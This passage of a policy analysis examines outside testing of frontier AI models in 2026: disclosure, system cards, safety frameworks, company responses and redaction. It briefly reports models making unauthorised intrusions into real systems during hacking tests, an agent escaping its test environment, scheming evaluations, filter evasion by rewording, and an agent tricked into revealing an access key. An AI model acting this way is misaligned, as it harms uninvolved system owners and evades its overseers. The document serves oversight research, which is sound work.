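| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | F |
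| Mistral, Large 3 | None disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | F |

Two to three weeks is 10 to 15 working days, fewer than the 20 that the EU's code gives as an example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both signed the code.

The number of testers can also overstate how independent the testing was. Four of the eight organisations on Meta's list worked with the company on biological risks, work that included planning and running tests and interpreting the results. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators, and OpenAI offers to pay all of its own, though some decline. Both companies said that payment never depends on the results. OpenAI listed only CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it, which suggests that Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio had some.

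OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished after many of its teams had begun using the model, so the results could inform the public release but not the decision to use the model internally. Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not disclose which came first.

The institute also looked for independent expert reviews of whether a company's own dangerous-capability evaluations were accurate and well designed, which is a more demanding check than an outside test. It found no mention of such a review for any of the nine models. METR has since reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, but such reviews are still rare.

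Disclosure has worsened at some companies. In the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's survey, from late 2025, xAI said that outsiders had tested Grok 4 for more than five weeks, but did not name them. Z.ai reported that a Chinese government-affiliated academy had tested its model. For their newer models, Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing, and xAI did not answer the survey. xAI may still use outside testers, but the public has no way to know. Google DeepMind reported that its longest test lasted two to three weeks, down from three to five.

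The grades depend heavily on how the panel weighed the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+ for risk assessment, although Anthropic named one outside tester and OpenAI named seven. Three of the six indicators in this area cover outside scrutiny, and each expert could decide how much each indicator mattered. One expert gave Anthropic credit for its strong internal tests of deception and of AI's ability to do AI research. The evidence for each company is therefore more useful than the grade for judging outside testing. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were true.

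### Two system cards

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both came out in the spring of 2026. This comparison draws on the Future of Life Institute's summaries of their system cards and on the companies' survey answers.

| Question | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested the model? | UK AISI, for hacking ability and for behaviour that might indicate misalignment | Two government institutes and several private organisations, for hacking, biological risks, deception and the strength of safeguards |
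| For how long? | Not disclosed | Two to three weeks at most |
| With what access? | Pre-release versions, with and without reasoning | Early versions and the launch candidate, some without refusals or filters |
| Who approved the wording? | Anthropic wrote its own summary of the findings | OpenAI agreed excerpts with evaluators or wrote summaries for them to check, and had the final say |
| Could evaluators publish separately? | Yes, after Anthropic's review and possible redactions | Yes, but results from before release needed OpenAI's approval |

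OpenAI disclosed considerably more. It also gave UK AISI information that attackers would not have, including the design of the system that monitors GPT-5.5 and the monitoring models' chains of thought. This helped the institute find weaknesses faster. A safeguard that survives such a test deserves more confidence than one that survives attackers who have to guess how it works.

Neither company gave evaluators control over the system card. If an evaluator wrote that it had found no dangerous behaviour but that two weeks were too short to be confident, the company could print the finding and omit the caveat. OpenAI lets evaluators check its summaries for factual accuracy, but a shortened summary can be accurate and still mislead. The evaluator's best remedy would be to publish its own report, but the company would have to approve, or at least review, any results from before release.

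Evaluators have sometimes used that remedy. OpenAI cited separate publications by METR, UK AISI and SecureBio, and METR reported that OpenAI's review had not led it to change its conclusions or tone. OpenAI also said that CAISI and UK AISI themselves prefer to keep the full findings of some of their tests private.

Apollo Research found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a "substantially elevated risk of catastrophic harm via scheming relative to tested baseline models". Scheming means pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. The finding only compares GPT-5.5 with other models, so it would still be true if they all posed the same worrying level of risk.

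METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity. Direct testing would have made OpenAI's card stronger. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, as partnerships. Anthropic's reliance on a single outside tester for Opus 4.7 may therefore not be typical of its current practice.

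### What safety frameworks promise

Developers set out their promises about testing future models in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent and combined the scores using weights they chose. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

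One criterion measures whether outsiders replicate the developer's capability evaluations or carry them out in its place. Anthropic scored 50 per cent, and OpenAI and Amazon scored 25. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI scored 10, and the other five companies scored zero. Even Anthropic and OpenAI involved outsiders at their own discretion. Every company scored zero on a related criterion, which covers promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

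Replication has very little effect on the overall score. Multiplying the weights at each level gives this criterion 0.75 per cent of the total:

0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.0075

A company that went from no replication to perfect replication would gain less than one percentage point. That weight seems too low, because replication is one of the few ways to discover that a company's own result is wrong. Stelling and colleagues published their weights and the reasoning behind every score, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the results.

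Scoring only the frameworks also changed the ranking. Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21 per cent to 20, because its framework contained firmer commitments. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers what companies do and publish, had given Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Both rankings could be right, since a company with firmer commitments than its competitor may still do less in practice.

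The researchers concede that they checked whether commitments exist but did not assess their quality. A company could score well for promising an audit and then hire an incompetent auditor. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They disclosed this, but it is a reason for some caution about G42's ranking. The study is also partly out of date because it scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

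### Whether companies act on the findings

The best evidence on what happens after an outside test comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings in stages:

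1. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
3. Of those, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk.
4. Companies had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response to 25 of the 179, or 14 per cent.

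To count as a response, a company's action had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

This definition is strict. If an outside researcher reported a way around a model's filters, and the company fixed it the next week but announced only "improved safeguards", the fix would not count. Neither would a fix that the researchers judged too small for the risk. The other 154 findings, or 86 per cent, therefore include an unknown number that companies dealt with quietly or in part, so the figure is not the share of serious warnings that companies ignored.

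The sample also leaves out private findings, such as those that UK AISI shares only with developers, and these may be the ones companies act on most. Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws, can be just as private. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first method that could reliably defeat GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, but it required participants to keep their findings confidential, according to the Future of Life Institute. If someone won the prize and OpenAI fixed the flaw, the public record might not show either event.

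Other limits could make companies look better than they are. The definition does not require anyone to check that a mitigation worked, so a company could announce a new filter that attackers defeat within days. Developers may also have ignored warnings that were never made public. Some of the latest findings were only about three months old when the analysis came out, which is enough time to publish a reply but little time to retrain a model.

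Governments responded slightly more often. The Belfer Center found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings but took binding action in only one case.

Casper and his co-authors compare evaluation organisations with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI needs formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Requiring a response is the easiest of these to justify. A developer could have 30 days to state publicly whether it has fixed a problem, disputes it or needs more time, and could keep dangerous details confidential. This would take little effort and would remove most of the uncertainty about the 154 findings. The EU's code already requires a similar explanation, but only to the AI Office.

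### When tests reached real systems

Evaluators can cause harm through their tests. In several tests during 2026, models acted on real systems belonging to people uninvolved in the test. Charnock and colleagues consider the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models the most notable example.

Outside evaluators were responsible for the test set-up in at least two other cases. In August, Nolan reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had gained unintended internet access during a hacking evaluation because Irregular, the contractor, had misconfigured the test environment. The model then entered another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Irregular said that the error was of the same type as one in an incident Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that the model had not escaped from a secure environment.

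In the other case, UK AISI, a government institute, counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking evaluations in July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not 19 separate incidents. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

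Both choices can make a test more informative but also make mistakes more dangerous. An evaluator should therefore have to justify internet access for each test, block every destination the test does not need, watch the model while it runs, and be able to stop it immediately. For many tests, a simulated network would be enough.

The main standards say little about these duties. The EU's code requires outside evaluators to have appropriate information security, which mainly protects the model and the developer's secrets. This requirement could be read to cover keeping a model away from other people's systems, but clearer wording would help. The White House accord covers unintended intrusions, but it addresses the companies, not their contractors. The conditions evaluators have written for themselves deal mostly with independence, access and publication.

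Incident-reporting rules have a similar gap. The EU's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois place the duty to report on developers. If a contractor notices that a model has entered a stranger's network, the developer may have to report it, but only if the developer finds out and the incident is serious enough to meet the legal definition. An intrusion that injured nobody might not qualify. The network's owner has the most urgent need to know, but a duty to tell a regulator does not guarantee that anyone will warn them.

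Rules that protect evaluators' independence can make incidents harder to investigate. The EU code, for example, bans keeping records of an evaluator's tests without permission. Google DeepMind keeps no such records unless the evaluator agrees to share them, and OpenAI offers the same protection on request where technically feasible. The evaluator may then hold the only full record of what the model did. If the evaluator keeps poor logs, it may be impossible to reconstruct an incident or identify everyone affected.

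Developers and evaluators could solve most of this in their contracts. The evaluator could keep complete logs for a fixed period and release them to the developer only after an incident. The contract could also name the person who can halt a test and set a deadline, perhaps 24 hours, for warning the developer and any outsider whose systems the model reached. Government institutes need the same rules, since UK AISI's tests went wrong even though no private contractor was involved.

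## What may be withheld, from whom, and why

An outside evaluation can have three audiences. The evaluator works with the raw evidence, a regulator may receive a report on it, and the public usually gets a summary or nothing. The same rule can let one audience see much more than another. In Illinois, the auditor will read a developer's documents in full, while officials and the public get redacted copies. Under the EU's code, the AI Office gets the developer's own test results unredacted, but the public gets at most a summary. The US government keeps even the rules of its early-access reviews from the public.

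*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), divides an evaluator's audience into the public, "trusted actors" such as governments and oversight bodies, and the developer, who needs the details of a weakness to repair it. By default, evaluators should be as open as possible. At a minimum, they should describe the purpose of the test, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. They may withhold other details for good reasons, some of which justify withholding more information, or withholding it for longer, than others.

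### Reasons for secrecy

Some details would help somebody build a weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon, how to carry out a critical step of an attack, and little-known facts about a particular pathogen. Such details may stay dangerous indefinitely, because human biology can't be patched the way software can. An evaluator can still publish the scores, describe how experts wrote and checked the questions, and perhaps include some invented questions that resemble the real ones.

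To decide which details are too dangerous to disclose, SecureBio checks material against BioTIER, its list of questions that it thinks models should refuse, and may also consult academics, civil society groups and governments. It is harder to justify withholding a result because it is embarrassing when the list was written in advance than when the judgement is made after the result is known.

Evaluators need to withhold the details of a flaw, such as a prompt that gets past a model's filters, only until the developer repairs it. Meanwhile, they can publish that a serious flaw exists and when they reported it. ISED recommends sending the attack method to the developer or a government institute, and giving the public a description too general for anyone to reconstruct the attack. Waiting for a repair protects fewer people when the model is open-weight, because those who have downloaded it can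 keep the faulty version.

Test questions lose their value once developers train on them, so evaluators must hide them above all from the company whose model they are testing. SecureBio does not give developers the answers to its private tests, and it reports only overall scores so that developers cannot target particular questions. It also keeps a "holdout" set that no outside organisation sees. If a model does much better on the other questions than on the holdout set, it may have been trained on those other questions. ISED warns that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of their questions, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training material.

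A small holdout set gives an uncertain result. ISED's example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent. With 25 questions the interval would be about twice as wide, so a drop of ten points on the holdout set could easily be due to chance. Evaluators can publish the questions once the test is too easy to distinguish between the best models.

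The case for withholding trade secrets varies with the kind of information. METR (2026) puts model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category. A release date stops being secret on the day of release, while a training method may keep its value until competitors discover it. An account of an internal incident may contain trade secrets, but the fact that an AI agent escaped its test environment is hard to call a trade secret. An evaluator can usually report what happened and how serious it was without explaining how the company built the agent.

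Only a government can release classified information, and it may take decades to do so. It could still announce that it had tested a model, name the broad risk it examined and say whether the developer had fixed the problem. The developer's engineers may lack the clearance to read the finding, in which case they would have to fix the weakness from a vague description.

Fear of lawsuits is a much worse reason for withholding information, because the secrecy mainly protects the company. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug was withdrawn. Patients needed the same data that could have exposed Merck to claims. California, New York and Illinois rightly omit legal liability from their permitted reasons for redaction.

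### A biological evaluation at three levels of detail

In April 2026 SecureBio had eight days to test two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. On 322 questions about practical virology, the newer version scored 52.0 per cent, higher than any human expert who took the test, though experts often answered only some of the questions. Another test, ABLE, had the model work through the stages of redesigning a protein for a dual-use purpose, one that could serve either legitimate research or harm.

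The table compares what SecureBio published with what it would have held as the evaluator. The middle column suggests what a regulator would need in order to check the conclusions.

| Subject | Public | Regulator | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on high-risk viruses | The groups of viruses covered, and a score of 64.7 per cent | A random sample of questions and answers | Every question and answer |
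| Protein design | The nine tasks and the software used, with the purpose masked | The purpose, and how closely the tasks resemble a realistic attack | The full tasks and reference answers |
| Refusals | The finding that the model sometimes refused a task and then completed it anyway | The most worrying transcripts, and what the developer did about them | Every transcript |
| Weak safeguards | The finding that rewording a request could weaken a refusal | The kinds of wording that worked, and whether a later fix stopped them | The exact prompts |

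The public version contains enough to support an unwelcome conclusion. Without publishing a protocol, SecureBio wrote that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained "a critical biosecurity consideration". But a reader cannot tell how closely the protein tasks resemble a real attack, because SecureBio masked their purpose. A regulator could judge the resemblance from the description in the middle column without holding every question, and a leak from its files would then do less damage.

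### What readers need to judge a result

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, lists what a developer should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria cover the test's relevance to a particular threat, its construction and grading, the methods used to get the model's best performance, the scores and their uncertainty, a comparison with human performance, and the developer's interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it.

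Under one criterion, the report should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. In the standard's hypothetical example, novices score 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, because real laboratory work is harder than the test, while one that scores higher might have that skill and the developer would need to test it further. The report should also state whether the developer chose the threshold before running the test, since a developer that chooses it afterwards could pick one to suit the result.

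STREAM lets developers withhold hazardous content in two ways. They can publish a sample question with the pathogen and the modification blacked out, as long as readers can still see what kind of answer it requires. They can also leave out sensitive details without losing points if they give them to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then makes a statement about them in the report. The value of that statement depends on how much access the independent party has and how willing it is to disagree with the developer in public.

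*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, at least one report fully met eight, the best report partly met another eight, and none met the remaining seven. The reporting on each individual test met fewer criteria than this combined total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

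None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how the developer drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. A developer might have security or commercial reasons to withhold the first two, though STREAM's redactions and outside statements would address most of these concerns. Security seems a weaker reason to withhold the third. Reed and colleagues accept that developers weigh many kinds of evidence together and cannot always set firm thresholds, so they ask only for indicative thresholds.

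Details that are safe to publish can matter a lot to how readers interpret a score. OpenAI's report gave o3 and an older model, o1, the same score of 59 per cent on SecureBio's virology test, so o3 appeared to be no better than o1. OpenAI had used a version with one correct option per question. When SecureBio later ran its harder version, in which a model must pick every correct option, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. A warning that the easier format might hide differences between models would still have helped readers, and it would have revealed nothing useful to an attacker.

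Margins of error need explaining too. SecureBio gave a margin of only 0.3 points for GPT-5.5's 52.0 per cent. That almost certainly describes variation between repeated runs of the same 322 questions. With a different set of 322 similar questions, chance could have moved the score by up to about 5.5 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 322) ≈ 0.055

ISED recommends reporting this wider kind of margin, because readers want to know how the model would do on other questions like these.

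The study is small and already old. It covered three companies that were unusually open at the time, and all three researchers had helped to write STREAM. They let the companies challenge the scores and thought reports were becoming more detailed. STREAM also measures only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a bad test, though readers would at least be able to see that the test was bad.

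### Sharing a finding without publishing all of it

A redaction with a stated reason tells readers what kind of material is missing and why. But they cannot check the reason, and a developer could describe an embarrassing paragraph as dangerous. It helps if the evaluator states whether the missing material matters. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, opens by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* makes the same statement about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

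A list of what was removed is better still. In an online reply about METR's report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. He added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers still have to trust METR on that point, but they can see that the list contains no test results.

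The company may have a lot of control before readers see any such statement. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence METR wanted to use, according to METR's summary (reposted by backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*). METR reported no important unmarked redactions in that case. Anthropic's redactions in October were much heavier.

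On-site review lets outsiders read material that should not leave the company. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of an audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. Because the evidence from an on-site review stays with the company, nobody else can easily check the reviewers' findings. An AI summary could omit the most important passage, so auditors should be able to compare samples of it with the originals.

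Giving the regulator a full report and the public a summary works well when the details are dangerous to publish but an official could use them to order a repair. It fails if the regulator has too few staff to read the report, because the public cannot see which warnings the regulator missed. Requiring the regulator to announce when each serious finding has been resolved would give officials a reason to keep up with the reports.

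Delayed release works for information that becomes less sensitive with time, such as software flaws and launch dates. The delay needs a fixed end, since a developer that can keep extending it can prevent release altogether. Delay does not help with a weapons protocol, which will probably be just as dangerous a year later.

### Confidentiality agreements and the right to publish

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's early pilots with the developers of GPT-4 and Claude took place under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. METR therefore asked people not to call these pilots audits.

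SecureBio's current principles are much stronger. Developers see its reports in advance and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer does not present SecureBio's findings out of context. It also corrects its reports publicly if it finds errors or changes its mind.

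A contract may give the developer more control than an evaluator's principles suggest, as OpenAI's terms did for pre-release results on GPT-5.5. SecureBio still published a critical conclusion about that model, which is some evidence that SecureBio is independent.

Confidentiality can also limit what evaluators say outside their reports. Under the policy it described in February, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, gives each non-public model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers working on a model see its answers. Staff may compare two companies' models using published results, but they should avoid remarks such as "no lab currently has anything close" to a certain ability, because a listener might infer something about unreleased models. They should also not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because declining to say the same about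 another model could then suggest that METR has access to it.

These precautions make sense, and developers would share less without them. They also mean that some of the people who know most about unreleased models have to stay out of public arguments about them. Publishing evaluation results promptly would reduce this problem, since staff could then discuss what was already public.

An agreement can also keep an outside evaluator's report from a regulator, and the EU's code permits this. The two sides could prevent it by writing an exception for regulators into the contract. A legislature could go further and make any clause that blocks a warning to officials unenforceable.

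### Legal privilege and evidence in court

Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators by exposing gaps between a developer's policies and its practice. The findings could also become evidence in an investigation or a lawsuit. Cooley therefore advises developers to review the role of legal privilege before their first Illinois audit.

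In American law, attorney–client privilege generally lets a company keep communications with its lawyers out of court if the communications were confidential and made to get legal advice. The privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it. If an engineer emails the company's lawyer for advice about a filter that fails one time in five, the email may be privileged, but the other side can still question the engineer about the filter. Giving the email to an outside auditor could end the protection, because the email would no longer be confidential.

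A developer cannot use privilege to withhold the published parts of an Illinois audit report, but it might have its lawyers run a rehearsal before the auditor arrives and claim privilege over the results. Rehearsals help find problems early, but there is a risk that the auditor will get a less candid account than the lawyers did. The auditor can guard against this by interviewing staff and reading original logs. Ordinary business records do not become privileged just because a company sends copies to a lawyer.

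Audit findings can help or hurt a developer in court. Suppose an auditor recommends a second filter. If the developer adds it and an attacker later gets past both filters, the report is evidence that the developer took care. If the developer ignores the advice, an injured person's lawyer would want the jury to read the report. Developers therefore have a good reason to act on findings, but also a reason to choose auditors who write vaguely. Rules that require specific findings, as Illinois law does for material deviations, make it harder for auditors to be vague.

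Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors" to protect auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow best practices. They want to avoid a liability gap, so the protection should not leave injured people with nobody to sue. Similar protection for developers would be harder to justify, because it would weaken their incentive to fix the problems auditors find.

Litigation risk has not prevented outside scrutiny in other industries. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers, security testers and product-testing laboratories under controlled terms. Investors can use a financial auditor's opinion without seeing every invoice because they know which standards the auditor followed. AI auditing has no equally settled standards, so readers of an AI audit need to see more of the evidence.

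### Who reviews redactions and who can keep a secret

Nobody has settled who should decide whether a redaction is justified. The developer knows its secrets but has an interest in hiding bad results. The evaluator understands the evidence but may want to be invited back. A regulator has more authority but may lack the expertise to tell a trade secret from common knowledge. An independent panel could have both the authority and the expertise, if it had funding and its members had suitable clearance. It would only have to decide whether each redaction had a permitted reason and whether a more general sentence could replace the missing text. A deadline of, say, ten working days could limit the delay to publication.

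The panel, like any regulator, would also have to protect what it read. Two incidents at METR in 2026 show how difficult that can be. In March, an attacker found a server that a METR researcher had set up outside the organisation's own infrastructure. A fault had silently disabled the server's login check. The attacker asked an AI agent on the server to reveal its access key for public models, then used the key for three weeks, stealing about $600,000 worth of usage. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal evaluations also use models heavily. The attacker got no sensitive information because the researcher had no access to any.

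In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database should have held only non-sensitive material, but someone had included some outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR believes the hackers never discovered it. METR already had a SOC 2 Type I certification, but this covers only the design of an organisation's controls on a particular date and could not prevent someone from later putting data in the wrong place.

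A regulator that held full reports on every developer would be a more attractive target for hackers. Confidentiality duties, such as those that bind EU authorities, discourage officials from leaking but do not prevent hacking. To reduce this risk, the regulator could inspect the most dangerous details on the developer's premises and keep only its conclusions and a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and an altered file would produce a different one. The regulator could therefore check later that the developer had not changed the files, and a thief who stole the hashes would learn almost nothing about their contents.

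Evaluators also lack clear rules for sharing findings across borders. ISED suggests evaluators could send jailbreak methods to the government institutes in the international measurement network, but does not set out a procedure. UK AISI, summarising a discussion among evaluators, wrote that what should be shared "remains an open question". Contracts may limit who can receive a finding, and sharing classified material requires its owner's permission. SecureBio takes legal advice on export controls, which can cover technical information as well as goods.

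Suppose British testers find that an American model gives real help with making a nerve agent. They can tell the developer, but sending the full transcript to the French institute might breach the testing agreement or require an export licence. They could more easily send a warning that gave the model's name, the type of weapon, how serious the problem is and when a fix is expected. The warning would leave out most of the technical detail and might still be enough for French officials to act. The developer should agree to such warnings before testing begins, because it will have more reason to object after a bad result.

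Open-weight models make the problem more urgent, because people in many countries may already be running a model when an evaluator finds a danger in it. Several of the best open-weight models come from China, which is not a member of the network. A warning that circulated only among members would not reach the developers of those models or the officials who supervise them.
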